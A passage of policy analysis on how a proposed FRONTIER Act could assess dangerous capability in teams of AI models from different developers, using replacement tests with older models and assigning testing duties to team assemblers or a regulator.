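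Testing every model with the best partner available would make the law cover far too much, because a weak model that only corrects spelling would pass if its partner did the rest. The tester can better estimate each model's contribution by replacing it with an older one. If the team still scores 62% with an older worker model but falls to 25% with an older lead model, the lead model matters much more. Sometimes either replacement would ruin the result, and then the tester can't tell which developer is responsible.

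The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for harm "in combination with other software" could make this worse. Another company's model is presumably software, so each developer might argue that the other's model made the material contribution. A replacement test would at least give a court some evidence.

A workable rule would base each developer's threshold on teams made only from its own models, and require whoever assembles a mixed team to test it. A company that sells such a team can reasonably bear that duty. A hobbyist who publishes a free scaffold probably can't, and may be anonymous. For combinations that are already popular, the regulator could run the test itself and tell both developers the result, much as the EU Code already expects providers to consider other software they can reasonably foresee.
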